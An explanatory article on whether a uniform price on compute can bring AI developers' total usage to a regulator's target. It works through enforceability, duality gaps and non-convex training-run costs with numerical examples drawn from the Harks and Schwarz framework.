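# Pricing compute to control how much AI developers use in total

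## What would it mean for a price to enforce a total amount of compute?

Compute, short for computing power, is the work that chips do when an AI developer trains a model, runs research experiments or answers customers' requests. Developers buy or rent as much of it as they find worthwhile, and no authority decides how much they use in total. A government or coalition of governments that wanted to set this total could write a limit into law. It could also charge for every unit of compute and let each developer decide what to give up, hoping that their combined use would fall to the intended total.

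A high enough price on compute will reduce the total that developers use, but it is harder to say whether any price will bring that total to a chosen figure. Researchers who study road tolls, auctions and data networks were asking the same question about their own resources long before anyone proposed taxing AI. They call a total *enforceable* if there is a price at which all the users, each acting in their own interest, choose amounts that add up to it. They assume that everyone pays, and treat how to make them pay as a separate problem.

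### Counting compute

The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on a chip. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which concerns the European Union's AI Act, presents two ways to estimate how many operations went into training a model, either from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long, or from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the training of a leading language model at close to 10²⁷ operations, and estimate that OpenAI uses about as many each year to answer prompts.

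A whole company's compute is easier to measure by counting its chips and converting them to a common type, usually Nvidia's H100 processor. The research group Epoch AI does this by comparing peak speeds. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. This measures a fleet's capacity at one moment, but a charge on usage needs a quantity that accumulates over time, such as the H100-equivalent-hour. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Real workloads get fewer operations out of the chip, so the choice of unit matters a little. Unlike a charge per operation, a charge per chip-hour also falls on idle or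 badly used chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) suggests who would pay. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, about 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, and amounts in between for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory, which add up to roughly 6 million for the five. The world's stock had passed 15 million by then, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). "The total compute of AI developers" could therefore mean roughly 6 million H100-equivalents or more than 15 million, depending on whether it includes smaller developers and the ordinary business uses of large technology companies.

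Even within the five, it is not always clear which company to credit with compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Some of those cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that its figures could change by 10 to 25 percent depending on who is credited with that compute. A regulator would have to settle such cases before it could tell whether it had hit a target.

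Still, compute is easier to meter than the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a handful of manufacturers and sit in large buildings that use a lot of power.

### Why anyone would want to fix the total

One reason to limit total compute is to reduce risk. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is based on the judgement that restricting computing resources and research into better algorithms would make it much less likely that someone soon builds an AI far more capable than people. Another reason is to slow AI progress. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of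 compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete, though the model leaves out the possibility that software improves itself without more hardware. A third reason is to limit electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to roughly double their consumption between 2025 and 2030, from 485 terawatt-hours to 950 in its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A newer IEA projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000.

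These motives do not all call for limiting the same quantity. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Only the second use advances capabilities in Gan's model, but all three draw power from the electricity grid. A limit on total compute therefore suits the goal of managing grid load rather well, but controls the pace of AI progress only roughly, because a developer could meet a lower limit by serving fewer customers without slowing its research.

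### The model

Take a stated period, say a year, and n developers. Developer i uses x_i units of compute during the year. The *load* is the total, x_1 + … + x_n, and the *target*, u, is the load that the regulator wants. (Where the regulator cares about several resources at once, u is a list with one load for each.)

A *price schedule* is a published rule that sets what a developer pays for its usage. For example, it might exempt the first million units and charge a high rate after that. The simplest schedule is a *uniform price*, λ, which is the same for every developer and every unit, so developer i pays λx_i for x_i units. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers two forms of compute tax, a charge per unit of server time and a percentage of spending. The first is close to a uniform price, but the second is not, because two developers may pay their suppliers different rates for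 the same compute and so owe different amounts of tax.

Using x_i units is worth v_i(x_i) to developer i. This is an amount of money: whatever the developer expects to gain from the compute, less the ordinary cost of getting it. (A one-year rental of an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, by Epoch AI's figures; λ comes on top of that.) The developer chooses x_i to make

v_i(x_i) − λx_i

as large as possible. Harks (2019), in *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification*, writes the problem in this form. The later and more general treatment, Harks and Schwarz (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Pricing in Nonconvex Resource Allocation Games*, has participants minimising costs instead, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.

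This formula makes some strong assumptions. The payment enters linearly, so a bill of $1 billion lowers the payoff by $1 billion whether the developer is a start-up relying on its last funding round or a division of a company with vast reserves. Economists call such a payoff quasi-linear. It rules out budget limits, so two developers with the same v_i use the same amount of compute even if one of them could barely pay for it.

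Developers are also *price-taking*, meaning that each acts as if its own usage had no effect on λ. This is nearly true of a motorist facing a toll, but less obviously true of OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates had more than a quarter of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025. If the regulator revises the price each year based on the previous year's total usage, a company that large has a reason to use less compute this year so that it pays a lower price the next.

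Finally, v_i depends on the developer's own usage and not on what rivals choose. This is a large simplification, because AI developers often explain their spending by citing their rivals.

### Convex costs

Most of what a price can and cannot do depends on the shape of v_i. Suppose a developer's value is

v(x) = 10x − x²/2.

The first small amount of compute is worth 10 per unit to the developer. After x units, a little more is worth 10 − x per unit, which falls to zero at x = 10. If compute is priced at 4 per unit, the developer keeps expanding as long as additional compute is worth more than that, and stops where 10 − x = 4, at 6 units. Those 6 units are worth 42 in total and cost 24, which leaves the developer with 18. Using 5 or 7 units would leave 17.5.

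A value curve of this kind is *concave*, meaning that its slope never increases as usage grows. Each further unit of compute is therefore worth no more to the developer, net of its cost, than the one before. Researchers often work with costs instead of values and call the same property *convex costs*, because the negative of a concave curve is convex.

At any price λ between 0 and 10, this developer demands 10 − λ of compute. That amount changes smoothly with the price, so the regulator can reach any amount from 0 to 10 by picking the matching price. Other developers may have value curves that are not concave. For example, if a training run is worthless until it is finished, its value curve is flat at first and then climbs abruptly.

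### Enforceable, weakly enforceable, uniquely enforceable

Harks and Schwarz credit Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004) with the first use of the concept of enforceability, for traffic that a planner steers with tolls. Put in terms of compute, their own definition runs as follows. A target u is **enforceable** if there are a price λ, zero or higher, and amounts x_1, …, x_n such that

- the amounts add up to u; and
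- each x_i is a best choice for developer i at that price, so that no other amount would give it a higher v_i(x_i) − λx_i.

The second condition makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own decision. Because v_i does not depend on rivals' choices, each developer can find its best choice without guessing what the others will choose.

Suppose the example also has a second developer, with value 8x − x²/2, so it uses 8 − λ units at prices up to 8 and nothing at higher prices. At a price of 4, the first developer uses 6 units and the second uses 4, so a target of 10 is enforceable. The regulator doesn't tell either developer how much to use, and the developer that gets more out of compute uses more of it.

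Now suppose the regulator announces a target of 24. Even with no charge, the two developers want only 10 + 8 = 18 units, and a charge cannot make them want more. The target is therefore not enforceable, but it is **weakly enforceable**, which means that the developers' best choices may add up to less than the target u provided that the price is then zero. In this case the target is a ceiling so high that developers stay under it without being charged. A regulator worried about an overloaded grid would be satisfied with that outcome. Without the requirement that the price be zero, a charge high enough to stop all usage would meet the definition for any target.

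Harks has a third definition, which the 2023 paper leaves out. If a single developer values every unit at exactly 4, up to a maximum of 10 units, then at a price of 4 it breaks even on any amount between 0 and 10. A target of 6 is enforceable because 6 is one of its best choices, but 0 and 10 are equally good, so the price gives it no reason to prefer the regulator's target. At a slightly higher price it uses nothing, and at a slightly lower price it uses all 10.

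A target is **uniquely enforceable** if some price enforces it and leaves developers no other best choices. The regulator can then reach the target by announcing the price, without advising developers which of several equally good amounts to pick. The two developers with curved values pass this test at a price of 4, because each has exactly one best amount. The developer with the straight-line value fails it, because its usage could land anywhere. A concave curve that bends everywhere guarantees uniqueness, but concavity alone does not, since a straight line also counts as concave. Harks's wording is slightly looser, requiring only that a single combination of amounts both adds up to u and consists of best choices. Taken literally, it would admit the straight-line developer, so a regulator needs the stricter version.

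All three definitions concern whether a suitable price exists. They don't cover how a regulator who cannot see v_i would find it. Harks and Schwarz use duality theory from optimisation to derive an exact test for existence.

### Where the mathematics comes from

In the road version, drivers choose routes, the resources are stretches of road, and the planner wants tolls that produce a given pattern of traffic. In markets for indivisible goods, each item for sale is a resource with a target of one, and buyers pick the bundle they like best at the posted prices. Weak enforceability comes from these markets, where an item that nobody takes must have a price of zero. The third source is congestion control on the internet. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analysed rules by which senders of data speed up and slow down. In Harks's version of this problem, every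 link has a capacity and a price, and each sender weighs the value of its bandwidth against what it pays for the links it uses.

Harks and Schwarz bring these fields, and a fourth on trading networks, under one set of definitions. They don't apply their work to AI developers, so treating developers as the participants and compute as the resource is an extension of it. That extension depends on the assumptions that developers value money linearly and take prices as given. The toll results of Fleischer and colleagues concern traffic in which each driver has a negligible effect on congestion, whereas there are only a few large AI developers.

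### Price and cap

If the price of a unit of compute is fixed, developers decide how much to use, whereas a cap fixes the total and lets the price adjust. Sastry and colleagues discuss a simpler policy similar to a cap, a yearly quota on AI chip production, and expect it to raise the price of compute and hurt those who already struggle to afford it. Bornstein and Bedi list a tax on computing operations as an option but favour cap-and-trade, in which a public body hands out a fixed number of allowances that companies may sell to one another.

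When the regulator knows every developer's value curve, the choice between a price and a cap makes little difference to the total. In the two-developer example, it can charge 4 per unit and get a load of 10, or issue 10 tradable allowances, which then trade at 4 each. The totals differ when the regulator is wrong about a value curve. Suppose the second developer's value turns out to be 12x − x²/2 instead of 8x − x²/2. At a price of 4, that developer uses 8 units and the load rises to 14. Under the cap, the load stays at 10 and the price of an allowance rises to 6.

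## When can one price per unit reach the target?

To find out whether any charge can produce the target, it helps to imagine a planner who decides how much compute each developer uses. The planner knows every developer's value curve and hands out compute directly, aiming to create as much value as possible without going over the target. Harks and Schwarz call this task the *master problem*. For compute, it means choosing the amounts x_1, …, x_n that make

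v_1(x_1) + … + v_n(x_n)

as large as possible while x_1 + … + x_n is at most u.

A real regulator couldn't solve the planner's problem, because it doesn't know the value curves. The problem still matters because any uniform price that reaches the target produces one of the planner's solutions. Whether such a price exists depends on a quantity called the duality gap.

### Three developers

This example adds a third developer to the two with curved values from the earlier example. After x units, the *marginal value* of compute, meaning what a little more is worth per unit, is 10 − x to the first developer, 8 − x to the second and 6 − x to the third. Without a charge, each developer uses compute until its marginal value reaches zero, so they use 10, 8 and 6 units. This load of 24 is worth 100 to them in total.

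Suppose the target is 12 units. If the planner gave each of the three developers 4 units, their marginal values would be 6, 4 and 2. Moving a little compute from the third developer to the first would then gain about 6 per unit and lose about 2. The planner can keep gaining this way until all three marginal values equal 4, which happens when the developers have 6, 4 and 2 units. The total value is then 42 + 24 + 10 = 76, compared with 72 for the equal division.

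A price of 4 per unit leads to the same division without a planner. Each developer adds units until their marginal value falls to the price, so the developers choose 6, 4 and 2 units. The load halves, from 24 to 12, but total value falls by only 24 percent because developers give up their least valuable uses first.

### From a limit to a price

To see when this works in general, replace the planner's limit with a charge. The planner may now go over the target, but loses λ for every unit above it and gains λ for every unit below it. The planner's score is then

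L(x, λ) = v_1(x_1) + … + v_n(x_n) − λ(x_1 + … + x_n − u).

Mathematicians call this expression the *Lagrangian*. Collecting the terms that belong to each developer gives

L(x, λ) = [v_1(x_1) − λx_1] + … + [v_n(x_n) − λx_n] + λu.

Each bracket contains only one developer's usage and is the payoff that developer maximises at a price of λ. The last term doesn't depend on usage. The planner can therefore maximise L by maximising each bracket separately, which is what the developers already do. Dantzig and Wolfe used the same separation in 1960 to break large optimisation problems into small ones.

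The highest score available at price λ, written μ(λ), is λu plus the developers' best payoffs. For any price of zero or more, μ(λ) is an upper bound on the total value the planner could achieve within the target, because an allocation within the target earns a credit of zero or more for unused compute, so its score is at least its total value. The table gives this bound for the three developers when the target is 12.

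| Price λ | Amounts chosen | Load | Bound μ(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 24 | 100 |
| 2 | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 82 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 3 | 15 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 76 |
| 5 | 5, 3, 1 | 9 | 77.5 |
| 6 | 4, 2, 0 | 6 | 82 |

The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best total value the planner can achieve. Here both are 76, so the gap is zero. The bound is lowest at the price where the load equals the target.

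### The theorem and its proof

The central theorem of Harks and Schwarz is about participants who minimise costs. Harks gives the version for participants who maximise value. In terms of compute, that version is as follows.

**A price λ enforces the target u with the amounts x_1, …, x_n if and only if those amounts add up to u and their total value equals μ(λ).**

No allocation within the target can be worth more than μ(λ). So if an allocation within the target is worth exactly μ(λ), it solves the master problem and the duality gap is zero.

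For the "only if" direction, suppose that λ enforces u. Every developer then makes a best choice, so every bracket in the Lagrangian is at its maximum and the score is μ(λ). The amounts add up to u, so the planner has no charge or credit, and the score equals total value. Total value therefore equals μ(λ).

For the "if" direction, suppose the amounts add up to u and their total value equals μ(λ). There is again no charge or credit, so their score equals their total value, μ(λ), which is the highest possible score. If some developer had a better choice at price λ, switching to it would raise that developer's bracket without changing the others. The score would then exceed its maximum, which is impossible. Each amount is therefore a best choice, and λ enforces u.

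A small change to the argument covers weak enforceability. When the load is below u, the score exceeds total value by λ times the unused amount. Total value can equal μ(λ) only if this excess is zero, so either developers use the whole target or the price is zero.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the value curves, so it applies even to a developer whose demand comes in large lumps, although the gap may then be positive and the target out of reach. It does require that payments enter the payoffs linearly and that no developer's value depends on how much a particular rival uses. Harks and Schwarz let each participant's costs depend on the total load, as long as each participant treats that total as fixed. For example, if heavy use of compute raised the price of electricity for everyone, the theorem would still hold for developers that ignored their own effect on that price.

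Harks and Schwarz describe the "if" direction as well known and credit earlier work, much of it on communication networks. They compare the "only if" direction to the first welfare theorem in economics. Under that theorem, when people buy what they like best at market prices, the outcome creates as much total value as possible. Harks and Schwarz's theorem also requires the gap to be zero and the whole target to be in use.

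Operations researchers reached much the same point in the 1960s. Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) covers both convex and nonconvex problems. Its main theorem, as restated in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966), is that an allocation that is best at some set of prices is also the best of all allocations that use no more resources. Any alternative that produced more value without using more resources would have been better at those prices too. This is useful to a regulator that sets the wrong price. If it charges 3 in the example, the load is 15 units instead of 12, but developers still put those 15 units to their most valuable use.

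In his abstract, Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but he warns that it may not find one. Brooks and Geoffrion then relaxed Everett's condition to let a resource with a price of zero remain partly unused, as weak enforceability also does. They noted that the relaxed condition is equivalent to a *saddle point* of the Lagrangian, where no change in the amounts would raise the score and no change in the prices would lower it. This is equivalent to a zero duality gap, so the mathematical core of the 2023 theorem was in place by 1966. Harks and Schwarz restated it in terms of separate participants who each respond to a price.

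### Why convex costs are enough

With convex costs, the duality gap is always zero. To see why, let W(u) be the highest total value the planner can achieve with a target of u. In the example, the first 6 units of compute create 46 in value, the next 6 add 30, the next 6 add 18 and the last 6 add only 6, so W is concave, like the developers' own value curves.

This happens because each developer's curve is concave. With a target of 6, the planner would give the developers 4, 2 and 0 units, and with a target of 18 it would give them 8, 6 and 4. The amounts halfway between these allocations are 6, 4 and 2, which add up to 12. Concavity makes the value of each halfway amount at least the average of the values of the two amounts around it. W(12) must therefore be at least the average of W(6) and W(18). That average is 70, and W(12) is 76. The same argument works for any two targets and any weighted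 average of them.

At any point inside a concave curve's range, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be the slope of such a line touching W at the target u. This slope cannot be negative, because a looser limit never makes the planner worse off. An allocation with a load of w is then worth at most W(u) + λ(w − u), so subtracting the charge λ(w − u) leaves a score of at most W(u). The bound μ(λ) is therefore no higher than W(u). It can never be lower, so the two are equal and the gap is zero.

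*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* presents the same picture and explains that economists call λ a *shadow price* because it is the rate at which the best achievable value changes as the limit changes. In the example, raising the target from 12 to 13 would add about 3.8 to total value, slightly less than the price of 4 because the curve flattens as it rises.

The theorem also requires the solution to use the whole target. Such a solution always exists if the target is no higher than unpriced demand. If a solution left some compute unused, the planner could gradually move every developer towards the amount they would choose without a charge. Total value would not fall along the way, because the curves are concave and total value is highest at the unpriced amounts. At some point the load would equal the target.

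With convex costs, a uniform price can enforce every target between zero and unpriced demand. In the example, the required price is 8 − u/3 for targets u from 6 to 24. Below 6, the third developer uses no compute and the price has to rise faster as the target falls, reaching 10 per unit when nobody uses any. With other curves, a target of exactly zero can be unreachable, because a developer would use a little compute at any price if the first small amount were worth an unlimited amount per unit. Harks proves a related result for several resources at once, assuming that extra usage never reduces total value.

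Targets above unpriced demand need a subsidy. To get the three developers to use 27 units, the regulator would have to pay them 1 per unit, and they would then choose 11, 9 and 7. The extra compute would cost more to obtain than it was worth, so total value would fall from 100 to 98.5, and the regulator would pay out 27. The definition of enforceability excludes negative prices, so this target counts as unreachable. The duality gap is still zero, since at a price of zero both the bound and the planner's best value are 100. The target fails because the planner's best solution uses only 24 of the 27 units.

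### Who gets the compute

A price that enforces u always produces a solution of the master problem, so the regulator gets the most valuable use of u units without knowing which developers value them most. In the example, the advantage over equal quotas is small, with a total value of 76 instead of 72, but it grows when developers differ more. If the three marginal values started at 14, 8 and 2, a price of 5 would meet the target of 12 and create a value of 105. Quotas of 4 each would create only 74, and the third developer would leave half of its quota unused.

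Developers may still prefer the quotas. In the original example, they pay the regulator 48 of their 76 under the charge and keep 18, 8 and 2, while free quotas of 4 units would leave them with 32, 24 and 16. The charge creates more value overall only if the revenue counts toward the total, which is reasonable when a government can spend it or give it back. If the regulator returned 16 to each developer regardless of usage, they would have 34, 24 and 18, and none would be worse off than under the quotas.

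Rationing by waiting time does much worse. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2020) models people who queue for scarce resources instead of paying for them. In a version of one of its examples, a small group gains 10 from each task it completes, a group ten times as large gains 1, and the small group would willingly do every available task. Giving it all the tasks would produce the most value, 10 per unit of time. In a queue, everyone waits equally long, so the small group gets only an eleventh of the tasks and the total value falls to about 1.8. The loss can be arbitrarily large if participants differ enough. Waiting also wastes time, whereas a payment transfers money to someone else.

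A uniform price allocates compute efficiently, but the regulator cannot also choose who uses the compute. Suppose it wanted each of the three developers to have 4 units, perhaps to stop the largest from pulling ahead. At 4 units their marginal values are 6, 4 and 2, so it would have to charge them 6, 4 and 2 per unit. No uniform price could produce this equal division, because it does not solve the master problem.

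The master problem counts what compute is worth to developers in money but leaves out any risk that their models pose to other people. At a uniform price of 4, the developer that profits most from compute gets half of the 12 units, and a regulator that wants to limit total compute for safety reasons may consider that developer the most dangerous. The regulator could reduce that developer's share by charging it a higher price, but would then have to estimate each developer's value curve and defend the unequal treatment.

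### When a price leaves the load undecided

A target can be enforceable even when the price does little to bring it about. The developer with the straight-line value was one example, and each additional developer of this kind widens the range of possible loads. Suppose two such developers each have a capacity of 10 units and value every unit at exactly 5. At a price of 5, their total load could be anything from 0 to 20. A target of 12 passes the theorem's test because the planner's best value and μ(5) are both 60. But the same price enforces every other target in that range equally well, so the regulator would have to ask the developers to choose amounts that add up to 12.

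One such developer is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the first developer from the earlier example shares the market with one that values each of its 10 units at 5. At a price of 5, the first uses 5 units and the second may use anything from 0 to 10. A regulator with a target of 12 has to set this price, because any higher price puts the total load below 5 and any lower price puts it above 15.

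A developer has only one best choice at each price if its curve is strictly concave, meaning that it bends everywhere. If two amounts were equally good at some price, the amount halfway between them would be better than both. The looser definition of uniqueness in Harks corresponds to the master problem having only one solution, which can happen even when a developer has more than one best choice at some price.

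Even strict concavity may not help much in practice if the curves are nearly straight. Suppose the marginal value for each of the two developers with capacities of 10 fell steadily from 5.1 for the first unit to 4.9 for the last. A price of 5 would then give a load of exactly 10, but raising the price by 1 percent would halve the load to 5, and lowering it by 1 percent would increase the load to 15. In the three-developer example, where marginal values fall steeply, a 1 percent error in the price of 4 moves the load by only 1 percent. How closely a regulator can hit its target therefore depends both on whether an enforcing price exists and on how quickly the value of additional compute declines.

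### Earlier versions for roads and data networks

The road version of the problem is harder in one respect, because drivers differ in how much they would pay to save an hour. If they all valued time equally, a planner could minimise average travel time by charging each driver for the delay they cause to others, an old idea called marginal cost pricing. To handle differing valuations, early proposals charged drivers different amounts for using the same road. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, object that such tolls are hard to enforce because the planner must know how much each driver values time. A regulator that charged AI developers different prices would have the same difficulty.

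Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, had already proved that one toll per road is enough when all drivers share a starting point and a destination. They used a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable tolls exist but doesn't construct them. Fleischer and colleagues extended the result to any number of starting points and destinations. They proved that tolls can produce any *minimal* traffic pattern, meaning one where no road could carry less traffic unless another carried more. Their proof uses linear programming duality, so it also provides a way to compute the tolls.

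This result does not carry over directly to compute. Drivers have to complete their trips, so the roads must carry a certain amount of traffic, but developers can choose to use no compute at all. Zero is therefore the only minimal load, and the toll theorem would merely show that a high enough price stops all usage. Harks makes this point about auctions, where buyers can also choose to buy nothing. For this reason, the version for value-maximising participants assumes that usage is worth having rather than that the target is minimal.

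Data networks are a closer match, because a sender can also send nothing. In the model of Kelly and colleagues, each sender has a concave value curve for bandwidth, and each link's capacity acts as a target. Harks and Schwarz rederive the model's main conclusion, that every list of capacities is weakly enforceable because concavity closes the duality gap. The price is zero on any link with spare capacity. Kelly and colleagues also proved that their rules for adjusting sending rates, some of which use shadow prices, converge to an optimum. But their senders can divide data as finely as they like, and the guarantee does not hold in general when data travels in indivisible packets.

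## What fails when developers' costs are not convex?

If developers' costs are convex, a uniform price on compute can bring their total use to any target up to the amount they would use without the price. Training a model may break that condition, because an unfinished run can be nearly worthless. There may then be no price that brings total use to a given target, even if developers could easily meet it when told how much each should use.

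### A developer that can use 0, 4 or 10 units

Suppose a single developer can use no compute, use 4 units on a small model worth 12, or use 10 units on a large model worth 50. The regulator wants total compute use to be 4 units.

No price makes the small model the developer's best choice. At a price of λ, the small model leaves the developer with 12 − 4λ, so it is better than having no model only if λ is at most 3. The large model leaves 50 − 10λ, so the small model is better than the large one only if λ is at least 6.33.

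| Price λ | Payoff from 0 units | Payoff from 4 units | Payoff from 10 units | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 or 10 |
| 7 | 0 | −16 | −20 | 0 |

No price per unit makes the developer stop at 4 units, because compute becomes more valuable as the developer uses more of it. The first 4 units are worth 3 each and the next 6 are worth 6.33 each, so any price low enough for the developer to buy the first 4 is far too low to discourage it from buying the other 6.

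As the price rises past 5, the developer's usage drops from 10 units to 0 without stopping at 4. This drop is a *jump*, and 5 is the developer's critical price. The regulator can enforce a load of 10 with any price up to 5, or a load of 0 with any price of 5 or more. It cannot enforce a target of 4, even weakly, because weak enforcement allows unused compute only at a price of zero, and at that price the developer uses 10 units.

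The blogger felipecalerof describes a similar difficulty in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, for a regulator that wants to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A tax set too low might have little impact, and one set too high might lose the benefits of using a tax instead of a cap. For the developer in the example, no tax rate avoids both problems.

Options that come in lumps do not always cause this problem. If the small model were worth 24 instead of 12, the first 4 units would be worth 6 each and the next 6 units about 4.33 each. Any price between those two values would make 4 units the best choice.

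### The concave envelope

A graph with usage on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis shows the same result. The developer's three options are the points (0, 0), (4, 12) and (10, 50). The *concave envelope* is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above all of them, like a string pulled tight over the top. Here it is the straight line from (0, 0) to (10, 50). At 4 units of usage the line has a height of 20, so the small model, with a value of 12, lies 8 below it.

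The best choice at a price of λ is the first point that a line with slope λ touches as it moves down from above. A steep line first touches (0, 0), and a shallow one first touches (10, 50). No line can touch (4, 12) first, because that point lies below the envelope. A price can only lead developers to options on their envelopes.

The distance of 8 is also the duality gap. A planner limited to 4 units can create a value of at most 12. The bound μ(λ), which is 4λ plus the developer's best payoff, is 32 at a price of 3, 20 at a price of 5 and 28 at a price of 7. It is lowest at the critical price of 5, where it is 8 more than the planner's best value. A developer that chose the small model at that price would also give up 8 in payoff.

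A point on the envelope between two real options represents a mixture of them. Putting 40 percent of the weight on 10 units and 60 percent on none gives an average of 4 units and an average value of 20. A developer might be able to achieve this average over a long enough period. If it built the large model in two years out of five, it would use 20 units in total and gain 100. A regulator could therefore meet a five-year target of 20 units at a price of 5, but not an annual target of 4. This assumes that a model is worth as much in the fourth year as in the first, which is doubtful because models go out of date quickly.

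### An exact test

Harks and Schwarz formalize this picture in a theorem. They define a convexified game in which each participant may choose any weighted average of its real options and receives the same weighted average of their values. With one resource, a mixture never needs more than two options, so each developer's value curve in the convexified game is the concave envelope of its real one. Their Theorem 3.2, in terms of compute and value, is as follows.

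**A price λ enforces the target u with the amounts x_1, …, x_n in the real game if and only if it does so in the convexified game and every x_i is an amount at which the developer's true value equals its envelope.**

The original compares total costs instead of checking each developer separately, but the two tests are equivalent. An envelope never lies below the true value, so the totals can agree only if the envelope equals the true value for every developer. The theorem also requires the envelopes to be finite.

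The proof relies on mixing not helping a developer that faces a uniform price. The payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from the options in it, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Each developer's best payoff is therefore the same in both games, and so is the bound μ(λ).

Suppose λ enforces u in the real game. By the duality theorem, the total true value equals μ(λ). The envelopes give a total at least as high, but no allocation within the target can be worth more than μ(λ), even in the convexified game. The two totals are therefore equal, so λ also enforces u in the convexified game. Conversely, if λ enforces u in the convexified game, the envelopes add up to μ(λ). If the true values match the envelopes, they also add up to μ(λ), so by the duality theorem λ enforces u in the real game.

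The developer with 0, 4 or 10 units shows why the values have to match. In the convexified game, a price of 5 enforces a target of 4, because the developer would gain 20 from 4 units and pay 20 for them. In the real game, it would gain only 12 for the same payment. The introduction to Harks summarises an earlier version of the theorem without this condition. Taken literally, that summary would wrongly imply that 4 is enforceable.

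Costs are convex in the convexified game, so every target up to unpriced demand has an enforcing price. The next step is to check whether developers can meet the target at that price using only options on their envelopes. A linear program can check this when each developer has a finite list of options. Harks acknowledges that convexifying the game shifts some of the difficulty into working out the envelopes.

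Electricity markets are not convex either, partly because some decisions in them are all-or-nothing. Harks and Schwarz report that other researchers have used their framework to compute prices for such markets when suitable prices exist.

### How far from the target?

Adding a developer with a smooth value curve does not close the gap in the total loads that prices can produce. Suppose the developer with three options shares the market with one whose value is 10x − x²/2, which uses 10 − λ units at price λ. As the price falls past 5, the load jumps from just under 5 units to just over 15, so no price gives a load of 12. A planner with 12 units would give 10 to the first developer and 2 to the second, but the second chooses 2 units only at a price of 8, when the first wants none.

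With any number of developers, there is still a limit to how far the regulator can miss the target. The regulator can start with a price high enough to keep the load below the target, then lower the price gradually. No developer wants less compute at a lower price, so the load rises until it either equals the target or jumps past it at some critical price. If it jumps, one or more developers are indifferent at that price between a lower and a higher amount. The load is below the target if they all choose the lower amount and above it if they all choose the higher amount.

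If the indifferent developers move up to their higher amounts one at a time, each move adds at most the largest single jump to the load. One of these moves must bring the load to or past the target, so the loads before and after it lie on either side of the target and differ by at most the largest jump. The nearer of the two is therefore within half the largest jump of the target. Both loads are enforceable because every developer is making a best choice throughout.

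**Some enforceable load lies within half the largest single jump of any target up to unpriced demand.**

The number of developers does not appear in this bound, so control is much finer with many small developers than with a few large ones. Suppose two industries each use 50 units when there is no charge. The first has 5 developers with the options from the example, and the second has 50 developers, each a tenth of that size.

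| | 5 large developers | 50 small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Options for each, in units | 0, 4 or 10 | 0, 0.4 or 1 |
| Value of each option | 0, 12 or 50 | 0, 1.2 or 5 |
| Size of each jump | 10 | 1 |
| Enforceable loads | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 1, 2, …, 50 |
| Largest possible miss | 5 | 0.5 |

For a target of 24, the closest enforceable load in the first industry is 20, whereas the second industry can reach 24 exactly. A planner in the first industry could also reach 24 by allowing two large models and one small one, for a total value of 112. The lowest bound is 120, so the duality gap is 8, the same as with a single developer. As a share of the bound, the gap has fallen from 40 percent to about 7 percent because the industry is larger, though the developers are as lumpy as before.

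### Who breaks the ties?

The bound guarantees only that a suitable combination of best choices exists. In both industries, every developer is indifferent at a price of 5, so the price alone does not determine the load, just as when value curves are straight lines. If each developer chose between its lowest and highest amounts by coin toss, the load would average 25. Its standard deviation would be about 11 units with 5 developers and 3.5 with 50, so the load would often miss the target by far more than half a jump.

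The regulator could name the developers that should go ahead, but the price would give them no reason to comply. The developers could also agree among themselves which of them should go ahead, but competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on how much each will produce.

Ties matter less if developers differ. Suppose the large model is worth 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58 to the five large developers, so their critical prices are 4.2, 4.6, 5, 5.4 and 5.8. Any price between 5 and 5.4 then gives a load of exactly 20, and nobody is indifferent. The regulator can get within half a jump of its target without instructing any developer, but it needs to know the critical prices fairly precisely. If it charged 4 instead of 5.2, the load would be the full 50 units.

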